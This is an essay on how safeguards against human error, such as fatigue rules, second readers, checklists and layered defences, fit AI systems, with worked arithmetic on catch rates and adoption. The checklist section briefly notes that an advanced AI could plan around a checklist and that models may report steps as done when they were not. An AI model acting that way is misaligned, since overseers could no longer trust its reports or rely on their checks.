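# Safeguards built for human error and their missing counterparts for machine error

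## How fatigue rules, second readers and checklists are built on known human errors

Hospitals, airlines and screening clinics have rules that assume staff will sometimes make mistakes. Pilots must rest after a set number of hours on duty. Two radiologists read the same mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A surgical team goes through a checklist aloud before the first cut. These are safeguards, rules or practices that prevent errors or catch them before they do harm, and each is based on something learned about how people fail. AI systems now do some of the same work. They also make errors, but not because they are sleepy or a ringing phone has made them lose their place. This raises the question of what should happen to these safeguards when a machine does the work they protect.

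One view is that people should be extra cautious with machines until somebody builds safeguards that fit them. Another is that the gap in safeguards is temporary, because people will learn how machines fail just as they learned how pilots and doctors fail. A third, from safety engineering, is that testing, monitoring and backup systems already fill much of the gap.

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a person or system goes wrong, such as skipping a step or inventing a source. The catch rate is the share of errors that somebody finds and corrects before they do harm. What actually reaches the patient or the passenger is the uncaught error rate:

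uncaught error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a clerk gets 4 entries in 100 wrong, and the office's checks catch nine out of ten of those errors. Then 0.4 entries in 100 go out wrong. A machine that gets 1 entry in 100 wrong makes only a quarter as many errors. But if the same checks catch just half of them, 0.5 entries in 100 go out wrong, slightly more than with the clerk. If the checks caught none, the machine would need a tenth of the clerk's error rate to match the clerk's final result. These numbers are illustrative, and others would favour the machine. Comparing accuracy alone is not enough, because the share of errors caught depends on how well the checks fit the errors.

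### Fatigue rules and duty-hour limits

People get worse at their work the longer they stay awake, and worse again in the small hours, when the body's daily rhythm is at its lowest. Nearly everyone shows both effects, and they can be predicted from a clock and a roster. A duty-hour limit, which caps how long someone may work in a shift or a week, can therefore be a simple rule that requires no test of the individual doctor or pilot.

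The laboratory evidence on fatigue is older than the rules. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US programmes that train doctors after medical school, traces the formal study of tired trainees to 1971, when researchers found that residents (doctors in training) made more errors reading a standard electrocardiogram after a night on call than their rested colleagues did. Earlier work with soldiers and student volunteers had linked lost sleep to poorer vigilance and thinking.

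This became law only after a patient died. Libby Zion, an 18-year-old college student, arrived at New York Hospital with a high fever late on 4 March 1984 and died at about 7:30 the next morning. Cohen (2014) recounts in *The Lasting Legacy of a Case that was "Lost"* that Zion had told the staff she took the antidepressant Nardil. They still gave her Demerol, a painkiller, to stop her shaking. The standard drug reference, kept at every nurses' station, carried a warning that the two drugs together could kill. No senior doctor came to see her that night.

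It remains unclear how much fatigue contributed to Libby Zion's death. In 1986 a grand jury declined to indict the doctors but sharply criticised their hours and the lack of supervision. According to ACGME, the grand jury linked the death to 36-hour duty periods. An encyclopedia entry on the lawsuit that followed, *Zion v. New York Hospital*, says the two junior doctors had each been working for 18 hours when they admitted her at 2 a.m. Both figures could be right if the doctors were halfway through a long shift, but 18 hours makes a weaker case against their hours than 36 would. ACGME says most people now blame the drug interaction, while a writer in The New York Review of Books concluded that after years of inquiry no one could be sure why she died.

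New York's health commissioner appointed a panel, the Bell Commission, which in 1987 recommended limiting interns and residents to 80 hours of work a week and 24 hours at a stretch, and having senior physicians present in the hospital. The state adopted the limits with effect from July 1989. At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Is First State to Limit Hours for Interns, Residents* described the 36-hour shifts and 100-hour weeks that had been customary. The regulation, New York State's *Title 10 New York Codes Rules and Regulations Section 405* (2023), gives the purpose as working hours that "promote the provision of quality medical care".

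National limits followed in July 2003, when ACGME capped residents' work at 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and continuous duty at 24 hours, plus up to six more for handing over patients and teaching. It meant the weekly cap to guard against chronic sleep loss, which builds up over many short nights, and the shift cap to guard against the acute loss of a single night. In 2011 ACGME cut the shift cap for first-year residents to 16 hours, but later restored it to 24. The weekly cap has not changed, and ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), a revision proposed in September 2026, keeps it at 80 hours.

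All these numbers rest on the same chain of reasoning: long shifts cause fatigue, fatigue causes errors, and errors harm patients. Shea, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, say the public finds this reasoning self-evident. Each link is a separate claim, and a limit on hours acts only on the first.

Europe set stricter limits, mainly to protect doctors' own well-being. *Resident duty hours* (Imrie, Frank and Parshuram, 2014) traces the 48-hour week of British trainees to a European directive that gave workers in many professions a right not to work excessive hours. A cap on hours can therefore be justified by workers' well-being or by the need to prevent errors, and only the second reason is relevant to whether a machine needs an equivalent.

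In aviation, too, the relation between the accident and the rule is awkward. On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 from Newark crashed into a house while approaching Buffalo, New York. Defense Daily's *Crew Errors Led to Fatal Colgan Air Crash* reports that all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, gave the probable cause as the captain's wrong response to the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column when the aircraft is close to stalling. The NTSB also listed four contributing factors, which concern airspeed, cockpit discipline, the captain's management of the flight and the airline's procedures, but not fatigue.

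The investigators looked for fatigue. The captain had spent the night before the crash in an airport crew room, and the first officer had commuted across the country overnight. The NTSB's *Colgan Findings* concludes that fatigue probably impaired both pilots, but that nobody could determine how much it contributed. The investigators' NTSB slides add that the errors were not specific to fatigue and that duty time was not an issue. The Christian Science Monitor's *Probe blames pilot errors for Colgan Air's Buffalo crash* reports that the board voted down a proposal to name fatigue as a contributing factor.

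Yet the crash led to the rule. The Department of Transportation made pilot fatigue a priority in the following months, according to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Final Rule on Pilot Fatigue*, and in 2010 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to regulate it. *FAA Issues Final Pilot Rest Rules*, from the law firm Littler, calls the crash "fatigue-related", which is more than the investigators had established. The final rule came out in January 2012 and took effect on 4 January 2014 (FAA, 2014).

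Its details show how closely a safeguard can follow a known human weakness. In FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), the agency speaks of the "universality of factors that lead to fatigue in most individuals" and then regulates those factors one by one:

- The longest permitted duty period shrinks at night, because performance can drop severely during the low point of the daily rhythm.
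- It shrinks again when a crew flies several legs, since each leg adds a take-off and a landing, the busiest and most dangerous parts of the job.
- Pilots whose body clocks have not adjusted to a new time zone get shorter duty periods too.
- Before each duty period that includes flying, they get ten hours of rest with a chance to sleep for eight.

The limit on consecutive night shifts is based on a model of sleep. In the model, performance deteriorated substantially after the third night in a row, but it was sustained for five nights when workers had a two-hour chance to sleep during each shift.

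Even when fatigue is predictable enough to write a rule for, regulators still have to decide that the rule is worth the money. The FAA had proposed that airlines assess their crews for signs of fatigue, but it dropped this and another proposal, explaining that such provisions were too costly or impractical. Limits on hours were cheaper. It also exempted cargo flights, although a cargo pilot's body clock works like anyone else's. Compliance would have cost cargo carriers a projected $306 million, while the benefit of avoiding one fatal cargo crash was roughly $20 million to $33 million.

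In both cases the accident created political pressure for a rule, though neither investigation proved that fatigue had killed anyone. Studies and models of fatigue then helped to set the limits in the pilots' rule. A dramatic AI failure could create the same pressure before anyone has comparable research on machine error on which to base a rule.

### Second readers

Limits on working hours are meant to prevent errors. A second reader, a person or machine that judges the same case again, is meant to catch the first reader's remaining errors. This safeguard relies on different people missing different things. For example, one radiologist may overlook a faint patch in the corner of a film that another notices.

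Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) tracked the eyes of readers searching chest films for small nodules and sorted the misses into three groups. In some, the reader never looked at the nodule. In others, the reader's eyes passed over it too briefly for the reader to recognise it, and in the rest the reader looked at it for longer but decided it was harmless. A second reader seems most likely to help with the first group, where chance plays a large part. It is probably less useful for the third, because two people who learned from the same textbooks may well misjudge a shadow in the same way.

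The value of a second reader depends on how rare shared errors are. A shared error is a case that both readers get wrong. Suppose each reader misses 20 cancers in 100. If their errors are independent, meaning that they coincide only as often as chance predicts, both readers miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the cancers, or 4 in 100. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second reading adds nothing and 20 in 100 are still missed. Real pairs of readers fall somewhere between.

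In breast screening, two readers each decide whether a woman should come back for further tests. Usually, the clinic recalls her if both say yes, gives her the all-clear if both say no, and sends the case to arbitration by a third reader or a panel if they disagree. Some clinics send a case to arbitration whenever either reader wants a recall, even if the two agree. Under both procedures, a cancer that both readers miss never reaches arbitration, because neither reader asks for a recall.

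Double reading grew out of research on tuberculosis rather than a single disaster. Birkelo and colleagues (1947) set out to compare types of film for mass chest X-rays and found that readers disagreed so much, with one another and with their own earlier readings, that the choice of film hardly mattered. Yerushalmy and colleagues (1950) then studied dual reading as a remedy. Breast screening has the same problem in a harder form, because only a handful of women in every thousand screened have cancer and the signs can be slight. Britain started its national screening programme in 1988, after the Forrest report of 1986, and double reading spread there clinic by clinic through the 1990s. European guidelines came to recommend it, but in the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

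Second readers are also used well beyond medicine. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects fifty older checks on power and error, from the football referee to the auditor, and several are forms of second reading. Swedish patients have a legal right to a second opinion on a serious diagnosis. Under the "four eyes" principle in finance, the person who enters a payment cannot approve it, on the grounds that "nobody sees their own mistake". The list also includes the old legal maxim that one witness is no witness, and the paper adds that one model checking one model is still only one witness. A human checking a machine may instead show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A reader who defers in this way is no longer the second reader that the arithmetic requires.

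### Checklists

Checklists address a narrower weakness. Skilled people do routine work largely from memory, and they forget steps in predictable places. The classic case is interruption, when someone stops halfway through a sequence and resumes one step too far along. People are also prone to forget steps that nothing around them prompts, and steps that come after the main goal is complete. The psychologist James Reason liked the example of photocopying, where people take their copies and leave the last page of the original under the lid.

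Checklists guard against forgetting steps that people already know. A few words per line can be enough, because the person only needs a reminder. In one common form of pilot's checklist, the crew sets up the aircraft from memory, then one pilot reads out each item while the other confirms its state. This catches any steps the crew forgot.

The pilot's checklist is usually traced to the crash of the Boeing Model 299, a four-engined bomber that Boeing had entered in a US Army competition. On 30 October 1935, at Wright Field in Ohio, it took off, climbed too steeply, stalled and came down in flames. Major Ployer Hill, the Army pilot at the controls, and Leslie Tower, Boeing's test pilot, both died. The crew had left on the gust lock, which holds an aircraft's control surfaces still while it is parked in the wind, so Hill could not bring the nose down.

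Unlike in the Zion and Colgan cases, the cause here was clear, and it was the kind of thing people forget. Releasing the lock was simple and had to be done before every flight, but the new aircraft gave its crew more such steps to remember than earlier types had. The Army still ordered a small batch for testing. According to aviation writers, the pilots who flew them drew up short checklists for take-off, flight, landing and after landing, rather than asking for longer training. The aircraft went into mass production as the B-17.

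Medicine borrowed the method decades later, most visibly in the surgical checklist that the World Health Organization issued in 2008. Some similar safeguards are older. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders mention that hospital staff write on the limb before an operation so that the surgeon cuts the right one, and count the instruments so that none stays inside the patient. They add that casinos rotate their dealers, which is in effect a fatigue rule, because dealers make mistakes if they do the same task for too long.

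A checklist assumes that whoever answers "done" has looked. People sometimes answer from habit, but they generally don't want to defeat the list. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the analogy with advanced AI fails here, because such a system can read the checklist and plan around it. Even much weaker models may report a step as complete when they never carried it out.

### Layers with holes

Few organisations rely on a single safeguard. Reason gave the standard account of how several work together, first in his book *Human Error* (1990) and then, in its best-known form, in a 2000 article for the *British Medical Journal*. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Every slice has holes, but the next slice normally stops an error that gets through, and harm follows only when the holes line up.

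The holes in Reason's slices come from two sources. Active failures are the slips and misjudgements of people in direct contact with the patient or the aircraft. Latent conditions are weaknesses that managers, designers and rule-makers built in earlier, such as thin night staffing or a confusing label, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason added that the holes, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving.

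Libby Zion's death fits this picture. She named her antidepressant when the staff asked, so the first layer worked. The resident who ordered the Demerol missed the conflict between the two drugs. He discussed her case by telephone with a senior physician, and they later disagreed about whether the senior physician had approved the Demerol. The printed warning was available on the ward. As her condition worsened, the nurses alerted the intern, who was looking after other patients two floors away. Cohen writes that the intern ordered a sedative and later had her tied to the bed. Any one of these layers might have saved her, but they were weak for related reasons. The late hour tired the junior doctors, kept the senior physician at home and left the intern with too many patients.

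In this model, extra layers improve safety only if their holes are in different places. If three layers each let through one error in ten, and they fail independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If the holes are in the same place, one error in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Designers therefore need to know roughly where the holes are before they can choose which layer to add. Reason also counted human variability as a defence in its own right, because people notice when something looks odd and improvise.

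Human organisations get some variety in their errors without planning it. Doctors trained in different places, slept differently last night and remember different near-disasters. A hospital group that installs the same fixed release of an AI model at twenty sites has the same weaknesses at all twenty. The next release may change those weaknesses at every site on the same day. That could be a great improvement if the new weaknesses are smaller and somebody has found them.

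### What each safeguard takes for granted

Schneier and Sanders list several features that make human error manageable. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge and in clusters, so one mistake in calculus suggests others nearby. They make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and they often admit what they don't know. Writing in January 2025, Schneier and Sanders judged that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, didn't fit this pattern because their errors seemed almost random and were stated with full confidence. Models have changed a good deal since then, and it takes evidence to establish whether their errors are really so patternless. The table lists what that evidence would have to address for each safeguard.

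| Safeguard | Human regularity that it uses | Assumption that may fail for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue rules and duty-hour limits | Performance falls with time awake and at certain hours, in nearly everyone | A clock can show when errors become more likely |
| Second reader | Lapses differ from one person to the next | Two readers seldom miss the same case, and neither simply defers to the other |
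| Arbitration | Readers who err separately tend to disagree | Disagreement marks most of the cases that need another look |
| Checklist | Memory drops familiar steps, above all after an interruption | The main risk is omission, and "done" means that someone checked |
| Layered defences | People and departments have different weak points and can improvise | Each layer has its holes in a different place, and staff know roughly where |

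## The case for extra caution with machines

Errors are easier to guard against when people expect them, and Schneier and Sanders argue for caution because they saw no pattern in the errors of early-2025 language models. A model might be as likely to produce a calculus mistake as the claim that cabbages eat goats, and its wording would be equally confident in both cases.

This makes checking slow. A manager who reviews a colleague's business plan can skim the easy parts and focus on the hard ones. But a model that can identify what makes a product profitable might still, in Schneier and Sanders's phrase, "forget what money is". The manager would then have to check every line of the model's plan with equal care, which may take nearly as long as writing it.

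They suggest research on training models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily, and on new ways to catch the errors that models do make. Some methods for catching human error work in part for machines. A model can double-check its own work, for example, though it may also produce a plausible explanation for a ridiculous answer. Other methods suit only machines, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which no human expert would tolerate. Meanwhile, they would limit AI to decisions that suit its actual abilities and consider the possible consequences of a mistake, just as people who make random, incomprehensible mistakes don't usually get to make important decisions.

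Schneier and Sanders concede that some machine errors are more like human errors than they look. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but pollsters have long known that it can change a person's too. Models also favour familiar names and lose track of the middle of long documents, and some of the tricks con artists use on people also work on them. Even if machine errors have a pattern, the case for caution holds because nobody has yet turned that pattern into a rule that staff can follow. Fatigue was predictable long before duty-hour limits existed, but its predictability didn't protect anyone until those limits were written.

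### Why a count of errors is not enough

Suppose an oncologist judges a cancer patient eligible for chemotherapy, but a medical AI classifies her as ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases and the AI in 990. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) uses this example to question whether a better track record is enough to decide which judgment to follow.

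In a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a man called Roger labels photographs and is nearly always right about which ones show cubes. Occasionally, however, he calls a cube a hippopotamus. These mistakes hardly change his accuracy, but anyone who heard one would start to wonder whether he knows what a cube is.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the nature and size of errors matter as well as their number. People can usually ignore nature and size when they judge a human expert, because they are prone to the same errors and know roughly what they are like. An oncologist who is wrong 50 times in 1,000 is mostly wrong in ways that other oncologists would recognise. People lack this knowledge about a machine's errors, so someone has to supply it by studying them.

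Rathkopf and Heinrichs call the hippopotamus kind of mistake a strange error. Such an error must result from something in the input that people cannot notice or would consider irrelevant, and the answer must be one that would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth. In one case, researchers made changes to a photograph of a panda that people could not see, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% probability. Strange errors can also arise without tampering, as when a classifier labelled a dragonfly a manhole cover, also with 99% probability. Rathkopf and Heinrichs attribute this to a difference in how people and machines arrange the possible answers. A person would find a hippopotamus a reasonable second guess for an elephant, but a machine's second guess may be something that no person would consider close.

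In medicine, the risk of a radical error grows with the number of possible answers. A system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses could mistake a brain tumour for meningitis because of an inscrutable pattern in the scan. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a yes-or-no question leaves room for a radical error. This is a problem for their own example, because its only possible answers are "eligible" and "not eligible", and a wrong answer looks the same whether a doctor or a machine gives it.

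Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, offer an argument that also covers yes-or-no questions. A doctor can tell when she is likely to do better or worse than her usual success rate, because she knows whether she is alert, whether the images come from an unfamiliar device and whether the case is a textbook one. She can't tell this about the machine, because a case that looks easy to her may be very hard for it. If the machine is right in 95% of cases and she is right in 85%, and they disagree, she can adjust her own figure for the patient in front of her, but not the machine's. This seems a better reason for caution than the hippopotamus example, since it applies to ordinary errors as well as bizarre ones.

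Another difficulty with the two percentages is that people can assess reliability at many levels, and comparing a doctor with a machine may give different verdicts at different levels. A machine might be better than doctors in general but worse than a particular doctor, or better overall but worse with a particular kind of patient. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), which makes this point, finds no obvious reason to prefer one level over the rest.

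Rathkopf and Heinrichs also argue that strange errors may harm patients without anyone deserving blame. On most philosophical accounts, people are blameworthy for a harm only if they were aware that their action would probably cause it, or neglected to find out. In Rathkopf and Heinrichs's view, engineers could not have foreseen what a strange error would look like, and no investigation could have told them. Developers who skip ordinary error analysis are still culpable for the ordinary errors it would have revealed, and anyone who knows that strange errors happen has to allow for them and tell patients about them. For compensation, Rathkopf and Heinrichs want restitution schemes that pay the injured without first identifying a guilty party, though such schemes would not catch any more errors.

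They do not argue for rejecting machines that make strange errors. They consider a rule that would let hospitals use a model only if its answer could never be more than a set distance from the truth, whatever the input. No finite amount of testing could prove that a model meets this condition. If the rule excluded many models, hospitals would lose some accurate ones that make strange errors and keep less accurate ones whose errors look familiar.

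### The break-even error rate

The uncaught error rate is e × (1 − c), where e is the error rate and c is the share of errors caught. In Rathkopf and Heinrichs's figures, the oncologist makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases and the machine makes 10. Suppose that colleagues, pharmacists and follow-up tests catch 80% of the oncologist's errors and none of the machine's. These catch rates are invented. Both would then leave 10 uncaught errors per 1,000 cases (50 × 0.2 for the oncologist and 10 × 1 for the machine), so patients would be no better off with the machine, even though it makes a fifth as many errors.

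Setting the two results equal gives the highest error rate at which a machine still matches the person it replaces:

break-even error rate = human error rate × (1 − human catch rate) ÷ (1 − machine catch rate)

The table applies this to an oncologist who makes 50 errors per 1,000, under two assumptions about how many of them other people catch.

| Share of the machine's errors caught | Break-even machine errors per 1,000, if others catch 80% of the oncologist's | The same, if others catch 90% |
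|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 |

The top row shows the limit of the argument for caution. A machine that makes fewer errors in total than the number of oncologist errors that go uncaught will do better than the oncologist, even if nobody catches any of the machine's errors. In the 80% column, missing safeguards can change which does better only if the machine makes more than 10 errors per 1,000. The threshold is much stricter where human safeguards are excellent. If others caught 99% of the oncologist's errors, an unguarded machine would have to make fewer than 0.5 errors per 1,000 to do better.

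These arguments concern machines that replace people. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that testing an AI agent alone conflates the agent's accuracy with the reliability of the whole system. It proposes measuring how much safer the system becomes when the agent is added as an extra layer. An imperfect machine that checks a tired oncologist's decisions could help catch more human errors, even if it makes too many errors itself to decide alone.

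Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If s is the average harm of an uncaught error, the quantity to compare is e × (1 − c) × s. Suppose that 8 of the machine's 10 errors are ordinary and 2 are radical, and that an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a radical error does 10. If nobody catches any of them, the machine does 8 + 20 = 28 units of harm per 1,000 cases, against 10 for the oncologist, whose 10 uncaught errors are all ordinary. If staff notice both radical errors because they are absurd, the machine's total drops to 8, below the oncologist's. These figures are again invented, but they show that a single average catch rate can mislead, because the result depends heavily on whether people catch the worst errors.

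### Deciding when nobody knows the catch rate

Hospitals that buy a new system usually have an estimate of its error rate from tests on past cases. They are much less likely to know how many of its errors their own staff will catch.

In the right-hand column of the table, the oncologist leaves 5 errors per 1,000 uncaught. The machine makes 10, so it needs a catch rate of at least 50% to match the oncologist. If staff are equally likely to catch 90% of the machine's errors or none, the machine would leave either 1 or 10 uncaught, an average of 5.5, and the hospital should narrowly prefer the oncologist. But those odds are a guess, and a small change to 60 to 40 in favour of the higher catch rate lowers the average to 4.6 and reverses the decision.

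Uncertainty about c matters because the hospital can reduce it. If the hospital had to choose once and for all, and cared only about the expected number of uncaught errors, it would need only its best estimate of c, and the uncertainty would not in itself be a reason to favour people. But it could first let the machine decide one case in twenty and count the uncaught errors. If the machine is equally likely to turn out well or badly, the overall uncaught rate during the trial would be about 5.03 per 1,000 instead of 5. Afterwards, the hospital would use the machine if it had turned out well, leaving 1 uncaught error per 1,000, and otherwise return to the oncologist, leaving 5. The expected rate after the trial is therefore 3 per 1,000, which is lower than if the hospital had permanently adopted or refused the machine at the start.

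The trial has to be large enough to show whether staff are good at catching errors. In a thousand cases, about one error would go uncaught if they are and about ten if they are not, which is a clear enough difference. But a thousand cases would probably not reveal a catastrophic error that happens once in 10,000, because there is a 90% chance that it would not occur at all.

### The charge of a double standard

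Many people think this argument is unfair to machines. The technology journalist Om Malik (2026) writes that "we forgive human error as if it were weather", and lists major outages and security breaches that he traces entirely to people. Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, observes that critics dismiss AI because its answers vary, yet a hundred security experts asked how to assess the same system would also give widely varying answers. McNeilly argues in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect* that the right comparison is with the best human available. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes evidence of a bias against machines from experiments in which people judged them more harshly than humans for accidents, especially when somebody got hurt.

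The bias is real, but it doesn't refute the argument for extra caution, which judges machines and people alike by the harm that gets through. A machine and an oncologist with the same error rate can let through different amounts of harm. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes a parallel argument about transparency. Zerilli and colleagues had argued in 2019 that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and that if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. The equivalent argument about errors would be that machines err no more often than people, and that if so, extra caution with them is mistaken. Even if the first claim is true, the second doesn't follow, because harm also depends on how many errors are caught. Malik, despite his irritation, ends up close to this position. "Defensive layers work because we know the shape of the holes",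 he writes, and he doubts that people know it for AI.

*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) makes a better version of the complaint, arguing that people are often reliable because written records, replication, adversarial review and other institutions expose their errors. Crediting humans with these institutions while judging a language model by its internal workings alone compares a whole social practice with one component. This is a fair criticism of the example above, which assumed that 80% of the oncologist's errors were caught and none of the machine's. Hospitals will still have pharmacists to catch errors after the machine arrives. If existing checks caught even half of the machine's errors, 5 per 1,000 would remain, compared with the oncologist's 10.

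The human figures need the same care. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that people sometimes informally put human performance on a given task at 95%, which is also the oncologist's score. Such figures often describe a single attempt, but people notice and recover from many of their own mistakes. A fair comparison would let the oncologist reconsider and would include the repeated questioning that Schneier and Sanders recommend for models.

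So the objection defeats one careless form of the argument, which assumes that the catch rate for machine errors is zero because nobody designed the checks for machines. The rate still needs to be measured, and it may change over time. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that even a correct answer can do harm if it teaches people to accept fluent text in place of a justified belief. If that happens, staff who begin by checking carefully will gradually check less, and the catch rate will fall even though the machine has not changed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore says safety reviews should assess whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's capacity to correct errors.

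### Unfamiliar errors that people can still catch

A second reader can catch an error without having predicted it. Anyone who glances at Roger's photograph will see that it shows no hippopotamus. One might therefore expect strange errors to be easier to catch than familiar ones, which a human checker is inclined to make too.

Under the definition of strange error, the answer would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth, and that condition weakens this reply. People who can see a photograph of a cube know the truth, so they can easily catch an absurd answer about it. But doctors use a machine to read a brain scan because they don't yet know the truth. A doctor who sees only the machine's answer and not the scan may find meningitis a plausible diagnosis, even when it is absurd.

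Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* describes an error by NarxCare, a system used in American pharmacies and clinics to score patients for the risk of drug misuse. It wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug shopper, someone who collects prescriptions from several doctors, because prescriptions for her pets were recorded under her name. No doctor who knew this would have made the mistake. Anyone who cross-checked her medical history could have found it, but according to Durán, her physicians didn't.

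Durán's broader objection is to Humphreys, who held that a single error like Roger's can be enough to stop treating an algorithm as reliable. Durán worries that this demands more certainty than any account of knowledge can supply. He would instead suspend trust in an algorithm only under the conditions where it fails, and restore it when those conditions pass or someone fixes the fault. For example, a face-recognition system that fails on people in surgical masks may still be reliable on bare faces.

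He also proposes a simple test: run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same egregious error recurs, the fault is probably systematic; otherwise, the first result may have been bad luck. Asking a language model the same question several times relies on a similar idea. This should expose errors that vary between attempts, but it will not expose errors the model makes every time, which are the most likely to reach every patient with the same unusual record.

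Unfamiliar errors, then, may still be catchable. Herrmann and colleagues cite studies in which people did predict how image classifiers would go wrong, although they doubt that the results carry over to medicine. The reply holds where someone looks at the original case and has time to do so. Hospitals can therefore raise c by showing the checker the scan along with the diagnosis, even before anyone has a theory of machine error.

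### The cost of waiting

Caution also harms patients. If a machine really would leave 1 error per 1,000 cases uncaught and the oncologist leaves 5, a hospital that decides 10,000 cases a year lets through 40 extra errors for each year it waits to adopt the machine. Nobody will hold an inquiry into these errors, because they look like ordinary medical failures.

The best real figures come from driverless cars. In an independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's own estimate that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, which implies about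 185 instead of about 1,025. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calls the results promising but says they need qualifying because of the method. Even if we allow generously for that, banning the cars until somebody understood every odd thing they might do would have led to many more injuries.

These figures don't refute the case for caution, because they count only the crashes that neither the car's backup systems nor other drivers prevented. They therefore measure something close to e × (1 − c) directly, and nobody has to estimate c. Driving is unusually easy to measure this way because crashes are obvious and immediate, and there is a large human record for comparison. If a machine misses a cancer, the patient may find out years later, and may never learn that a machine was involved.

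*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how quickly to adopt a technology whose harms are uncertain. In its analysis, society learns about the risks over time, and it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. When damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest combining a tax with rules that limit the technology to sectors where adoption carries little risk.

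Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different result by changing one assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge of harm arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In Gans's model it arrives only through use, and wider use makes a warning more likely. There are two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each, but if the technology turns out to be harmful it also does damage d, which is greater than b. The chance that it is harmful is μ, and δ is the weight given to the second period. If society can reverse course, adopting everywhere in the first period is worth

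b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period if no harm has appeared, since society drops the technology if harm appears. Suppose b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one third. With learning, it is worthwhile up to about 49%, so it can be right to accept an expected loss at first to learn whether the technology is harmful. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in this threshold where the expression gives a plus, which would make the threshold much higher.) If adoption is irreversible, then with the same numbers, adopting everywhere at once is best only if the chance of harm is below about 21%, and for a range of higher probabilities Gans finds it best to start with partial adoption.

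A laboratory can measure a machine's error rate on stored scans without risk to anyone. It can less easily measure whether a busy doctor at four in the morning will notice that the machine is wrong, because that depends on the doctor, the ward and the hour as well as on the machine. Gans's assumption therefore seems closer to the truth for the catch rate, c, and a pause in which nobody uses the machine would teach hospitals little about it. But a few hospitals can measure it for the rest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a shorter article for general readers, Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments to identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

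### Caution about scope and pace

The case for caution therefore supports limits on where machines decide and how fast their use grows. It gives little support to keeping machines out whatever the evidence, because a hospital that does so never learns the catch rate and cannot discover that it was wrong.

Limits on scope would mean using machines first on tasks where errors are noticed quickly and staff can undo them, or as an additional check on people who still make the decision. Limits on pace would make each expansion depend on how many errors got through. A hospital would also need to keep enough people who can still do the work. Dismissing its radiologists in the first year would turn Gans's reversible case into the irreversible one, and a disappointing trial result would come too late to act on.

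Someone still has to decide how few uncaught errors are acceptable. Where people already do the job and keep records, the human rate of uncaught errors is a natural place to start. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that some uses, such as emergency response and acute clinical triage, have no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one. It recommends that regulators set acceptable rates through public deliberation, much as experts once settled on aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, and says that no major jurisdiction has yet done so. Without such a rate, a hospital could carefully test a triage system, count every uncaught error, and still not know whether the system had passed.

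## The case that the gap is temporary

The view that the gap is temporary is based on the history of safeguards against human error, all of which were once missing too. A hospital in 2026 may have no agreed failure rate for its triage system, but hospitals once had no limits on doctors' hours either. Each safeguard came about after an accident drew attention to a failure mode. People studied it, somebody wrote a crude first rule, and others improved it. New York's limits on residents' hours took effect about five years after Libby Zion died, the pilots' rest rule almost five years after the Colgan crash, and Army pilots had checklists soon after the Boeing bomber crashed in 1935.

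Machines should be easier to study than people. Nobody could rerun the night of Libby Zion's death with rested doctors, but engineers can often give a machine the same input again, read the log and change one thing at a time. When they find a fault, they can correct every copy of the software. On this view, missing safeguards show only that a technology is young, and machines call for no more caution than any other new tool.

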